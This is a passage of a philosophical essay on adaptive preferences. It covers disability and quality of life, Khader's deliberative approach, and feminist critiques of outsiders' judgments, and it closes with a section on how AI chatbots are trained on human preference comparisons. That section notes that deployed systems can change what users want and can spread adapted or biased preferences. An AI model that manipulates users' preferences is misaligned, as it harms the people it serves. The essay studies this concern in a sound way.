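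Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a 1994 study of people with high-level quadriplegia, paralysis of the arms and legs from an injury high in the spine. In the study, 86% of them rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of the emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected they would do the same if they had the injury. The staff knew far more than most people about spinal injuries, but they see patients in the first hours, not ten years later.

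The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called this kind of disagreement the "disability paradox". *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) reported interviews with 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. This counts against the belief that a serious disability nearly always makes life bad. It does not show that disability makes no difference, because the figure does not include a comparison with similar people without disabilities.

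Other studies have mixed findings. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them still disabled to some degree, called their health good or excellent. Gill also cites a comparison of 190 physically disabled people with 195 others that found no differences in life satisfaction, frustration or mood. But the list was compiled with Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so it may favour positive findings. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* cites evidence that disabled people are significantly less happy and less satisfied with life than others. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which people's wellbeing fell when they became disabled,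 sometimes for the long term. It fell more steeply among those who became disabled when young or old than in middle age. Outsiders often underestimate disabled people's wellbeing, but becoming disabled can still make people's lives worse.

### Why the two groups disagree

Disabled people may use the rating scale differently. A woman might rate her life 7 out of 10 before an accident and 7 again two years after it, because 10 now means the best she can expect with her injury. Her rating would then hide a real decline in her quality of life. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, cites research showing that people rate their health by comparison with others of about their own age, and that they answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. The same research suggests that differences in how people use the scale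 cannot be the main reason for the disagreement.

Researchers can avoid vague words like "good" by asking for a trade. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be worth as much to her as, say, ten years in her present state. If she says eight, the state scores 0.8. A year is the same length for everybody, so her answer depends less on what she means by "good". She also has to rank one life above another, so her answer is a preference in the strict sense, which a satisfaction rating is not, since someone can be very satisfied with her life and still want a cure.

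A second explanation is that disabled people really have adapted. They learn new ways of doing things, change their goals and find purpose in activities they had not tried before. Outsiders who picture the first months after an accident may judge those months correctly but wrongly assume that later years will be the same.

Albrecht and Devlieger thought that people with a good quality of life had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and had built harmonious relationships. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people living with ALS (a disease that progressively paralyses them) and a feeding tube, disputes this. It argues that people asked about their quality of life treat their handicaps as facts of life and report the good things they still experience, rather than weighing the good against the bad. On this account, constant pain or being unable to communicate lowers the quality of life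 they report because it gets in the way of good experiences. If that is right, disabled and healthy people may be answering different questions, because healthy people count the handicap itself against the life.

The focusing illusion explains the disagreement through the way healthy people imagine a disability. They concentrate on what would change. A woman who pictures herself paralysed thinks of stairs and bathrooms, and forgets the conversations, music and family quarrels that would go on much as before. Graham adds that healthy people often underestimate their own ability to adapt, which would make their predictions even gloomier.

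These explanations can all be partly true. The outsiders may be right if disabled people have only changed how they use the scale, but they are wrong if disabled people have adapted or if the outsiders have focused too narrowly.

Outsiders can also be too optimistic. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, notes that people with depression rate their own condition as worse than the public does, and that chronic pain does lasting damage to wellbeing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people normally stop paying attention to a situation that stays the same, but pain and depression keep drawing their attention. Outsiders therefore cannot correct their estimates of other people's wellbeing by raising all of them.

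### Barnes's objection

Someone could accept this evidence and still say that disabled people are content only because they have adapted to a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued against this in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), mainly targeting Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she attributes to Sen and Nussbaum the view that a preference is adaptive if it arose from constrained options and is for something suboptimal. To apply the second condition to a contented blind woman, an outsider must already believe that blindness makes her life worse. But her testimony was supposed to be evidence about whether it does, so the outsider cannot dismiss it because blindness is bad and then defend that view of blindness by calling her testimony unreliable.

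The assumption that disability reduces wellbeing was easy to make without noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016), most philosophical discussions of wellbeing simply took it for granted until the previous decade.

Barnes does not think all contentment is reliable. She would distrust a kidnap victim's preference for captivity, because it comes from a wrong done to the victim. She contrasts such extrinsic influences with intrinsic features of a person, such as sex or sexuality. Prejudice may make a gay man's life harder, but nobody should call his preference for being gay adaptive. Barnes argues that disability is also an intrinsic feature, so others should trust disabled people's preferences in the same way.

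Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, replies that an intrinsic feature can also deprive someone of an important capability. Barnes herself observes that no amount of social awareness would fully relieve chronic pain. Begon therefore distinguishes conditions such as deafness and dwarfism, which deprive people of central capabilities mainly because others have designed society without them in mind, from conditions such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, which do so regardless. The division depends partly on technology. Someone who cannot walk lacks mobility until she gets a wheelchair, after which her main obstacle may be a building with steps.

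In her later book, Barnes holds that a disability may be good, bad or indifferent for a person, "depending on what it is combined with". Someone who is deaf and in constant pain may be badly off, but Barnes would not infer that from the deafness.

### What would justify calling the contentment adaptive

An outsider can avoid Barnes's objection if he supports each premise with evidence that does not take the badness of disability for granted.

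For premise 1, he needs a reason beyond her blindness to think that she wants what she wants because she lacks alternatives. Someone who became paralysed at 30 has lived with and without the condition, and Elster wanted governments to give extra weight to people who know both sides. Most doctors who doubt such a person have known only one. Begon's later chapter adds that many disabled people refuse cures they are offered. When a deaf woman turns down an implant, her reason is not that hearing is unavailable to her, although growing up deaf may have taught her not to want it. She may also simply dislike surgery.

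To support premise 2, he needs evidence that her contentment is a poor guide to how her life is going. It would be a poor guide if people in her position said they were content however badly things went, as the adapted women did when they called their damp homes fine. But disabled people's answers vary. Depressed patients rate their condition very low, and nearly half of the more seriously disabled people whom Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed did not call their quality of life good. This is some evidence that people are reporting how their lives are going and not just making the best of things.

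An outsider could also look for things that nearly everyone agrees are good for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* lists happiness, rewarding relationships and knowledge as examples. He can find out whether a blind woman has friends without assuming anything about blindness, and if she has none, he has a reason to doubt that her life is going well. If he added sight to the list, he would be assuming that her blindness makes her life worse. Begon points out that Nussbaum's capability to use the senses need not mean all five. Begon also cites a deaf and blind writer, quoted by Barnes too, who told sighted readers that they did not realise how many things are tangible.

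A list can also exclude people in a less obvious way. *What Do 'Humans' Need?* (Davies 2023) discusses theories on which a good life requires the capacity to make and pursue plans. If so, some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot live well, whatever anyone does for them. Many of their carers disagree, because they see people who are happy or have loving relationships. Carers are outsiders too, but they have much better evidence than a theorist who has never met the person.

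Premise 3 requires the outsider to know enough about the particular person. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that the autonomy-based and wellbeing-based accounts of adaptive preferences would both rule out any blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their lives.

People who cannot speak are the hardest to know about. Some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state are aware. Researchers discovered this by asking patients to imagine playing tennis or walking through their homes, and looking for the matching activity in brain scans. In one study, 4 of 23 patients produced it on request. One man, presumed vegetative for 12 years, used this method to answer that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

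Graham contrasts such findings with surveys in which 82% of healthcare professionals and 64% of the public said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. Respondents were judging a state in which the patient is unaware, so the surveys do not show that people misjudged this man's life. Nor do his answers show that he thought it worth living. Graham concludes that those who say such lives are not worth living have to prove it, since letting somebody die normally harms them.

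Graham's reasoning is also relevant to premise 4, because the evidence outsiders need depends on what they intend to do. Some disabled people may overestimate how well their lives are going, but Graham thinks it highly implausible that someone who says her life is good would be better off dead.

### Losses that contentment hides

Some adaptation does hide a loss. Jølstad reports a list by the bioethicist Paul Menzel and colleagues of ways people adapt to illness. Some, such as learning new skills and choosing new goals, seem to improve a person's life. Others are denying that anything is wrong, forgetting what full health is like, and expecting less. Menzel and colleagues argue that these should not count when a health service distributes resources.

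Expecting less is the most familiar of these. Van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2017) observe in *Quality of life in a broader perspective* that isolated people can come to feel they need no more company, although care could still improve their lives. For example, a man who has stayed indoors since his stroke might say that he doesn't miss his card club, then go back every week once a neighbour builds a ramp over his front step. He still valued the club, although he had seemed content without it. The neighbour could suspect this without believing that a stroke ruins a person's life, because she knew that he used to go and that the step was in his way.

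Jølstad adds that even the bad forms of adaptation do some good, because they reduce suffering. If two people have the same illness, and one is contented through denial while the other is miserable, the contented one is better off in at least that respect. Contentment is therefore good evidence of how much a person suffers, but weaker evidence of what she is missing. As with Terlazzo's stonemason, what would help her now may differ from what would have been best before.

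Begon argues that people can judge their own wellbeing correctly and still be owed more than they ask for. This applies to the people with quadriplegia who rated their lives average or better. They can be right that their lives are going well, and it would still be wrong to cut anyone's care for that reason.

### Whose ratings should guide health spending

Health economists often compare treatments by how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a worse state counts as less, and death counts as 0. The value given to a worse state depends on who is asked, because patients who have adapted to it often rate it higher than members of the public who are imagining it.

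Suppose, with invented figures, that the public rates life with a certain paralysis at 0.4 and patients rate it at 0.8. One treatment would cure a paralysed patient who has 20 years to live. Another would save a paralysed patient from a fatal infection, giving her 20 more years but leaving her paralysed. Each costs £192,000, and the health service will pay up to £20,000 per QALY.

| | Using the public's rating (0.4) | Using patients' rating (0.8) |
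|---|---|---|
| Gain from the cure | 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12 QALYs | 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY | £16,000, so the service pays | £48,000, so it refuses |
| Gain from saving her life | 20 × 0.4 = 8 QALYs | 20 × 0.8 = 16 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY | £24,000, so the service refuses | £12,000, so it pays |

Under the public's rating, she would get the cure but not life-saving treatment for an infection, and under the patients' rating she would get the life-saving treatment but not the cure. If the rating is *q*, the cure gains 20(1 − *q*) QALYs and the life-saving treatment gains 20*q*. These always add up to 20, so any increase in one reduces the other by the same amount. Ethicists have called this the QALY trap.

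A similar dispute arises over newborns when a hospital cannot treat them all. *Disability, discrimination and death* considers a policy of treating one baby ahead of another who would have cerebral palsy and be unable to walk. Defenders need only claim that being able to walk is generally better for a person, not that life in a wheelchair isn't worth living. Critics can reply that children with cerebral palsy report similar satisfaction to other children. If patients' ratings were the only guide, this reply would remove most of the reason for preferring the baby without cerebral palsy.

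For depression, the public's ratings have the opposite effect. If the public rates a depressive illness at 0.7 and patients rate it at 0.5, a treatment that restores full health for ten years gains 3 QALYs by the public's rating and 5 by the patients', so relying on the public would undervalue the treatment. Norway also gives priority to severe conditions, and it measures severity by how many good years of life a patient loses. The woman in the paralysis example loses 12 of her 20 years by the public's rating and 4 by the patients', so the choice of rating affects how severe her case looks.

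Jølstad argues that judgments of an illness's severity should account for how easily patients as a group adapt to it. This seems fairer than judging each patient separately, which could give someone who copes well lower priority for treatment than someone with the same condition who copes less well.

The case for using the public's ratings is that members of the public have not had to lower their expectations. But they are not neutral judges either if they focus on what they would lose. It may be better to ask disabled people what their lives are like and the public how much each part of life matters. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, a British questionnaire, asks people who use care services about eight parts of their lives, including food, safety, company and dignity, and weights each part using the answers of about 1,000 members of the public. Van Loon and colleagues report that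 the developers found no substantive differences between the public's weights and those of service users. This suggests that disabled and non-disabled people may largely agree about what makes a life good, and disagree about how much of it a disabled person has, which the disabled person usually knows better.

Adaptation can still affect the questionnaire's results, because the highest answer is that the person has as much of something "as I want". The man who had stopped wanting to see his card club could have chosen that answer before his neighbour built the ramp.

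### One answer, two conclusions

Suppose two officials hear a woman with a spinal injury say that her life is good. They agree that 90% of people with good lives would say so, and that 60% of people with bad lives would too, because they have adapted. The first official believed beforehand that 10% of people with her injury have good lives, so he should now put the chance that hers is good at about 14%. The second believed that 70% do, and should now put it at about 78%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same answer, but the first still thinks she is probably badly off, while the second thinks she is probably doing well.

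The first official may also be so sure such lives are bad that he puts every contented answer down to adaptation, and so decides that people with bad lives say they are content just as often as people with good ones. Then no disabled person's report of being content could change his mind. He should instead take his starting figure from people who have lived both with and without the injury, and check whether people with the injury complain when something else in their lives goes wrong.

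Jayamma, the brick carrier, also seemed to accept her situation, but an outsider can explain why she was badly off without deciding whether to believe her: the kiln paid men more for lighter work. Someone who thinks a contented blind woman is badly off should be able to point to something comparable, such as an employer who will not hire her.

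## Who may judge, and what they may do: Khader and the anti-paternalist objections

Suppose an outsider correctly points to such a fact. A woman eats after her husband and sons, there is seldom much left, and a blood test shows that she is anaemic, but she says that she gets all the food she needs. According to premise 4 of the outsider's argument, he may give her words less weight or act against them. Serene Khader thinks his suspicion is only a reason to talk to the woman, and that the two of them should settle together whether anything is wrong and what to do about it.

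### Khader's three conditions

In her chapter of Drydyk and Keleher's *Routledge Handbook of Development Ethics* (2019), Khader accepts that all or most preferences are adapted to social conditions. She uses the phrase "inappropriately adaptive" for the ones that should worry a development agency. In her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), these are preferences that meet three conditions:

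1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. She could plausibly change it, and would endorse the change, if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

Khader keeps her conception of flourishing, or living well, minimal and vague, and wants people from different cultures to work it out together. It would include having enough to eat, but not any particular diet or way of running a household.

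The woman who eats last seems to meet conditions 1 and 2, but nobody yet knows whether she meets condition 3. A nun from the same village may eat just as little for religious reasons. If she would still eat that little in a rich convent, after careful thought, Khader would not call her preference adaptive.

Khader's definition does not mention missing options, and her book does not require that bad conditions caused the preference. She left out the causal requirement because she did not want to portray deprived people as mere victims of their conditions. But without it the definition covers too much. A woman in a slum may have started smoking for the same reason as her rich cousin, and would gladly stop if a good clinic opened nearby. She meets all three criteria in the definition, though poverty had nothing to do with why she smokes. In an article published the year after the book, Khader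 required a causal link with oppression, but a preference can meet that requirement if it would disappear in better conditions, as the smoker's would.

Khader defines adaptive preferences in terms of wellbeing because, she argues, tests of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences (Khader, 2009). Someone may eat strawberries instead of yogurt without reflecting on the choice, but nobody needs to intervene. Many people who help to perpetuate their own deprivation, however, have thought about it carefully.

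### From suspicion to a conversation

Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it lets institutions promote flourishing even among people who do not currently want everything that flourishing involves. It is deliberative because those people help to decide what flourishing would mean in their own lives, whether any of their preferences conflict with it, and what the remedy should be. An aid worker who notices that a woman has a preference that looks harmful would treat it as a *suspected* adaptive preference and ask her about it. The two of them would choose a remedy only if they agreed that something was wrong. Khader also expects remedies to work better when the people concerned have helped to design them.

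She thinks the conversation is necessary because practitioners tend to misread what they see. One mistake is "psychologizing the structural", which means blaming a defect in someone's mind for something that her circumstances explain. Agarwal, who described the women with hidden savings, also wrote about South Asian women who seemed to accept that men deserved more and better food. Some of them ate at secret picnics, or pretended to be possessed by spirits so that they could eat forbidden foods. They pretended to accept the inequality because their long-term supply of food depended on their husbands' goodwill, so a course to raise their self-esteem would have helped them little.

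Practitioners also misidentify trade-offs. A woman may have unprotected sex with a husband who could infect her with HIV, because refusing might cost her his income or lead him to beat her. An outsider who treats flourishing as a single quantity may conclude that she does not care about her health. Khader would say that she cares about health, income and safety, and cannot have them all. Lectures about HIV will do little for her until she has money of her own or somewhere safe to go.

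Khader also warns against confusing difference with deprivation. A visitor from a country where most adults expect a home of their own might pity a woman who shares two rooms with her mother-in-law. If the woman says she would hate to live alone, she may be living well in a way unfamiliar to the visitor.

To guard against these mistakes, the handbook chapter suggests starting from the assumption that people do not usually want what is bad for them. Of the two officials who drew opposite conclusions from the same answer about a spinal injury, Khader would side with the one who began by expecting a good life. This default seems right because many apparent adaptations turn out to be bargains, but an aid worker should be willing to abandon it for a particular group if the evidence is strong.

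The procedure's weak point is that the two people in the conversation are not equals. If the aid worker controls the food rations, the woman may agree with whatever diagnosis she hears, and condition 3 will appear to hold when it does not. It would help if someone who does not distribute aid held the conversation, and if the woman could refuse the remedy without penalty. The aid worker could also return a year later to see whether the woman had kept up the change without anyone watching.

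When the aid worker and the woman disagree, the aid worker can still believe that the woman is harming herself and leave the offer of help open, but she has no mandate to go further. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer flourishing are difficult cases for her theory. One could argue that their preferences harm others by keeping oppression going, for example if a mother who eats last teaches her daughters to do the same. That would make interference less paternalistic, but it is a poor reason to coerce the mother, who contributes little to the custom and whose health already suffers from it.

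### Paradigm cases and look-alikes

Khader later divided adaptive preferences into kinds, partly in response to critics who said that theorists portray poor women as having completely absorbed their oppression. The paradigm case is selective value distortion, in which a person has come to value something that harms her while her other values remain healthy. Khader cites research from Tanzania on wives who think that beatings do unruly women good. Such a wife may still be determined that her daughters will finish school, so an aid worker could start from her concern for them and ask whether she would want their husbands to beat them.

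The other kind is a trade-off that circumstances force on someone. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who marries off her daughter because she cannot feed her and thinks the girl will survive only with a financially stable husband. The paper argues that such cases look like adaptive preferences but are not, and that the term should refer to psychological traits. This fits the distinction between adaptation and constrained choice, because the mother still wants to keep her daughter at home and would do so if she had enough food.

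Khader's three conditions cannot separate the two kinds. The marriage is bad for the family's flourishing, the mother agreed to it under terrible conditions, and she would gladly reverse her decision in better ones. The three conditions would also fit another mother who believes that girls ought to marry at 13 but could change her mind. The difference affects the remedy, because a sack of rice each month might keep the first girl at home but not the second. Each girl's interests are at stake as well as her mother's, so an outsider who protects her is not simply being paternalistic towards the mother.

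### Values that people will not weigh

The procedure assumes that people are willing to discuss their preferences. A critic who supports Khader's general approach objects that the word "preference" lumps together beliefs, choices, desires and values, and that values need special care. A person's values are central to her sense of who she is, so an attempt to change them can cause inner conflict and distress and make her less able to act. Some values are what moral psychologists call sacred values, which people refuse to weigh against other things, as a mother would refuse to consider any price for her child.

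Suppose another anaemic woman is a widow who gave up fish and eggs when her husband died. If an aid worker asks her how much illness his memory is worth, she may find the question offensive and end the conversation. Khader's best reply is that someone can know what is wrong with a preference without knowing exactly what should replace it. Her example is female genital cutting, which communities might replace with new coming-of-age rituals that cause no injury. Similarly, the widow could keep avoiding fish and eggs but take iron tablets and eat more lentils.

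That works when the value does not require the harm. If the widow thinks she ought to suffer, no substitute will do. Khader can reply that a person who would never endorse a change fails condition 3, so her preference is not inappropriately adaptive and nobody needs to correct it. But the aid worker can find this out only through the kind of conversation the critic warns against. The critic's division into four helps here, because the aid worker could start with beliefs and choices, asking whether the widow knows that her diet is making her tired, and leave the value itself alone unless the widow brings it up.

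Another critic questions the need for condition 3. If flourishing is what matters, it should make no difference that the nun would never change her preference and another woman might, since both are equally hungry. Khader says that a preference is really a person's own if she would keep it in better conditions. The critic replies that this is a point about autonomy, which Khader meant to keep out of the definition, and proposes openly using both flourishing and autonomy. A preference would then be adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person had no alternative that she recognised and could take seriously.

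The proposal protects more people than Khader's definition does. The critic's example is a clinically depressed man who prefers not to seek help. On the proposal, if he has other options that he thinks worth serious reflection, his preference is his own and society should not scrutinise it, even if others think it is bad for him. This is a lot of deference to someone whose illness affects what seems worth considering, though one could reply that depression may leave him with no other option he thinks worth serious reflection.

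Rosa Terlazzo also looks at the person's options. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, distinguished two kinds of respect we owe people and argued that Nussbaum's account shows only one. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, proposed an account meant to show both. It sets requirements for the options a person has, but not for which of them she comes to prefer. A woman who eats last could therefore be autonomous if she had good alternatives and rejected them.

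These accounts are easier to apply than Khader's in one respect. An aid worker can often find out whether a woman has ever had a serious alternative, whereas condition 3 requires predicting how she would think in a life she has not led. On all of them, though, it makes sense to offer the woman a real alternative before anyone has decided whether her preference is adaptive.

### Scrutiny in one direction

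In August 2002, an Islamic court in the Nigerian state of Katsina convicted Amina Lawal, a divorced woman who had given birth, of adultery and sentenced her to death by stoning. Over five million people signed an email petition to save her. The following May, two representatives of Nigerian organisations that supported Lawal asked people to stop signing protest letters. They said the petition endangered her and contained errors, including a false claim that her execution was imminent. In *Saving Amina* (2005), Alison Jaggar used the case to criticise how Western philosophers think about poor women in other countries.

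Uma Narayan, in *Sisterhood and "Doing Good"* (2019), adds that Nigerian groups had won seven or eight similar appeals in the previous three years, using Islamic law itself. In another case, a state governor illegally brought forward a teenager's flogging and boasted of resisting "letters from infidels". Lawal had not adapted to anything, so hers is not a case of adaptive preference, but it shows that outsiders can be right about what is good for a woman and still harm her by acting on it. Signing a petition also seems far milder than the responses at the bottom of the aid worker's scale.

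Jaggar worries that work like Nussbaum's encourages readers to think that local culture is the main cause of poor women's suffering, that Western countries have nothing to do with it, and that women are better off in the West. She doubts that Nussbaum would accept these claims in such simple terms. But a philosopher who studies only the preferences of women in poor countries will tend to find the fault there, and will not notice trade rules and lending policies that help keep those women poor. Jaggar wants Westerners to begin by addressing their own governments' part in the harm, or, in her phrase, by "taking our own feet off her neck".

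She also describes how Nussbaum answers the objection that many poor women do not accept the capabilities as universal values, which is to say that unjust circumstances may have corrupted their desires. Used as a method, this answer can make the women's opinions irrelevant. Suppose a researcher shows a list of capabilities to 100 women, and 40 reject it. If she attributes all the disagreement to adaptation, she can report that nobody with sound preferences rejected the list. She could have reported the same thing if 90 had rejected it.

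Nussbaum could reply that the list never depended on a vote, and that people who have had the capabilities rarely want to lose them. This answers the objection only if she is as suspicious of agreement as of disagreement. A woman who praises the list may have adapted to what an aid agency wants to hear. The researcher could ask both groups what they have experienced and what they would risk by answering differently, and give the 40 equal weight if their answers hold up equally well.

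Narayan extends Jaggar's complaint by reversing the usual situation. Nobody asks feminists in India or Nigeria whether they have a duty to rescue women in the United States, although many American women suffer from men's violence. She asks readers to imagine foreign donors running a large part of Western countries' welfare programmes, including programmes to empower their women. She thinks Western citizens would object even if the donors meant well and did some good. Jaggar accepts that foreign funding of women's organisations has dangers but does not think it is necessarily imperialistic. Narayan is more pessimistic, and would rather Westerners worked at home to change their own countries' policies.

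The natural reply to both objections is to extend the scrutiny to people who now escape it. In the handbook chapter, Khader suggests studying how advantage and luxury distort the preferences of the powerful. A banker who works 80 hours a week and says he never wanted to know his children would be a good first case. *Missionary Positions* responds to the comparison of Western feminists with colonial missionaries by defending work for universal human rights, while granting that activists should recognise how little they may know about local cultures. This is a fair answer to Jaggar, who accepts that many non-Western cultures treat women unjustly. It is less convincing against Narayan, because an outsider who is modest about her knowledge still has more power.

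### The average Third World woman

Jaggar and Narayan both draw on Chandra Mohanty, a postcolonial feminist who criticised Western feminist writing for portraying "the average Third World woman" as poor, uneducated, bound by tradition, sexually constrained and above all a victim. Mohanty pointed out that this image flatters the writers, since by contrast Western women appear educated, modern and in control of their own bodies and decisions.

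This image raises an outsider's estimate of how many women have adapted their preferences before he has met any of them, so he will discount a refusal that he would accept from a colleague. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives examples from writing about why teenage girls leave school. One researcher says that girls in sub-Saharan Africa "are unable to negotiate and make decisions" about their lives and bodies. Others say that girls in Vietnam "have little space to exercise their agency and imagine new futures". An official who read only this might run confidence classes in a district where the girls left because the school charged fees.

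Mohanty's opponents can say that an offensive generalisation about millions of women does not make a careful claim about one village false. Researchers may have based such a claim on what the girls themselves told them. In 1992 Nussbaum went further and accused some people who criticise generalisations about women of excusing "ancient religious taboos, the luxury of the pampered husband, ill health, ignorance, and death". The philosopher Susan Okin asked why a woman who moves to the United States from a more patriarchal culture should have less protection from male violence than other women there.

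These replies work against anyone who thinks that respecting other women means saying nothing about how men treat them, but they do not apply to Khader. Khader (2017) argues in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* that Western feminists wrongly compare other cultures with an idealised West, when they should ask which forms of power would bring more justice for women where they are. An official could ask this about the school fees and still condemn a father who kept his daughter at home by force.

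### The wrong of being judged incompetent

Most of these objections are weaker if the outsider is well informed, but one is not. Khader describes paternalism as treating a person as though she were not the best judge of her own interests, and some anti-paternalists hold that this wrongs a competent adult even when the outsider is right.

Suppose an official pays a widow's pension in food parcels because he thinks she would give the cash to her son. He is right, and without the parcels she would go hungry. She can still complain that he decides how to use his own salary, including how much to give his children, and that he has no business deciding this for her. Better food would not answer her complaint. Mill's main reasons against interference do not quite capture it, because they largely depend on outsiders being likely to get things wrong.

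This objection applies to discounting as well as overriding, because an official who privately disregards what the widow says has already judged her incompetent. Begon argues that pervasive mistrust of groups who already have little voice is a serious epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. She thinks this mistrust may be wrong even when no one uses it to justify interference.

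However, doubting something a person says is different from doubting her competence. A doctor who has given a patient a painkiller will not rely on his report that his ankle feels fine, and the patient has no reason to feel insulted, since she would treat anyone's report the same way. Similarly, an official may think that anyone who had always lived in damp houses, himself included, would be a poor judge of damp. But he wrongs the woman if he doubts her because she is poor or from a particular caste, and would have believed a richer woman with the same history.

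Begon notes that believing everyone can also be unjust, because people who have adapted to mistreatment may not report it. If a widow says she needs no pension, an official can doubt her and pay it anyway, because she remains free to give the money away.

A defender of parcels could add that an insult matters less than hunger. That is plausible if the widow would otherwise starve, but it does not show that the insult was harmless, and the official still has a reason to look for a remedy that avoids it. For example, he could pay the son a separate benefit, so that she had less reason to go without.

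Even the conversation Khader proposes may be insulting, because the aid worker has singled the woman out over doubts about her judgment. The woman may reasonably wonder why nobody asks the aid worker to explain her own habits. It would help if the aid worker said why she was asking and answered the same questions about herself, and if the woman could end the conversation without losing anything.

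### What each position permits

The table applies these positions to a competent adult whose preference an outsider suspects is adaptive. Most of the writers did not discuss the six responses on the aid worker's scale one by one, so several entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Asking and informing | Adding options | Giving less weight | Refusing to help | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
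| Mill | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a private opinion | Sometimes, but not by withholding help that would improve her | No |
| Nussbaum | Yes | Yes, whether or not she asks | Yes, when deciding what to provide | Not if it takes away a central capability | Generally not |
| Khader | Yes, and before anything else | Yes, with her help in choosing them | Provisionally, until they have talked | Not as a way of forcing a change | Not to correct her preference |
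| Jaggar | Yes, if the questions go both ways | Yes, starting with harms that the outsider's own country causes | Not merely because she rejects the outsider's values | No | No |
| Narayan (2019) | Seldom a Western outsider's task | Mainly by changing policies at home | Not a Western outsider's task | No | No |
| The objection to being judged incompetent | Yes, if she may decline to answer | Yes, if she may refuse them | Only on evidence that would count against anyone's report | Not to correct her | No, even if the outsider is right |

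## AI systems that learn from adapted preferences, and that change them

An aid worker who doubts a woman's answer can at least ask her about it. The people who train AI systems collect preferences from thousands of strangers, usually as a choice between two texts, and seldom learn the reasons for the choices. Once a system is in use, it can also change what its users want.

### How a choice becomes a reward

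Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from a large amount of writing. Developers then use human judgments to turn the model into a useful assistant. Usually, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train a second program, a preference model, to predict these picks. The preference model then scores new replies, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores, called rewards. A user's thumbs-up can supply the same kind of information. Developers now also train on artificial data based on written specifications, but human feedback still plays a central role (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

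The most common formula for turning people's choices into scores puts the chance that someone picks reply A over reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If 75% of people pick A, the formula gives A a score about 1.1 higher than B's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 women who carry bricks at kilns like Jayamma's ask a chatbot how to make their wages last. Reply A is a weekly budget. Reply B is the same budget with a note that some kilns nearby pay women as much as men. Seventy-five women pick A:

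- 25 have never had any prospect of higher pay and no longer want it
- 25 would like equal pay but are afraid that their employer will see the message
- 25 already know about the other kilns and prefer a shorter reply

The preference model receives the same record from all 75 who picked A, so it learns to score A 1.1 higher than B. If the 25 women who have adapted had picked B, the split would have been even and the scores would have been equal.

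Further training can then teach a chatbot to always give the higher-scoring reply, which is the one the majority picked. Such a chatbot would send A to everybody, including the 25 women who picked B and girls who have only just started at the kiln. Adapted preferences would then influence what other people hear about, which is the use Breakey warned against.

It also loses distinctions that matter for judging a preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that current methods treat mistakes as preferences, so an unskilled chess player could appear to be losing on purpose. They think it is more accurate to say that such methods learn a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs, moods and biases. A system that learned from Aesop's fox would give grapes a low score, although his mistake was about how they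 tasted.

Nobody knows how much adaptation such data contain. The survey in Benin found little sign of it among poor people, which suggests that ignorance of the options and fear may distort the data more often than adaptation does. The preference model cannot separate these causes either.

### Where the objection entered AI research

Alignment is the task of making AI systems act as people want them to, or as they ought to. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compared six things a system might align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, their interests, and moral values. Gabriel objected to relying on revealed preferences because people want things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and have preferences that adapt.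 On the third point, he cited Sen and warned that a system that followed adapted preferences could be acting on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

Gabriel describes people who have adapted as wanting less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. But a person can have one without the other, as Vasanti did. Behaviour can also mislead a system when nobody has adapted. Gabriel notes that many sets of preferences can explain the same conduct, and that choices give information only about options people actually encounter. A system that watched Asha go to the kiln each morning would never learn that she would rather work in a sewing workshop.

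Using informed preferences would correct some errors, but someone would have to decide how to adjust the preferences people show. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person can still want to harm herself. He is more sympathetic to interests, such as health, education and social relationships, and cites the capabilities approach as a way to measure them. By this standard, a system could recognise that Jayamma's pay was unfair even if she did not complain. He suggests that AI should not act against people's interests, but he does not think interests are enough, partly because an action can be in a person's interest without anyone being entitled to take it. He ends up looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

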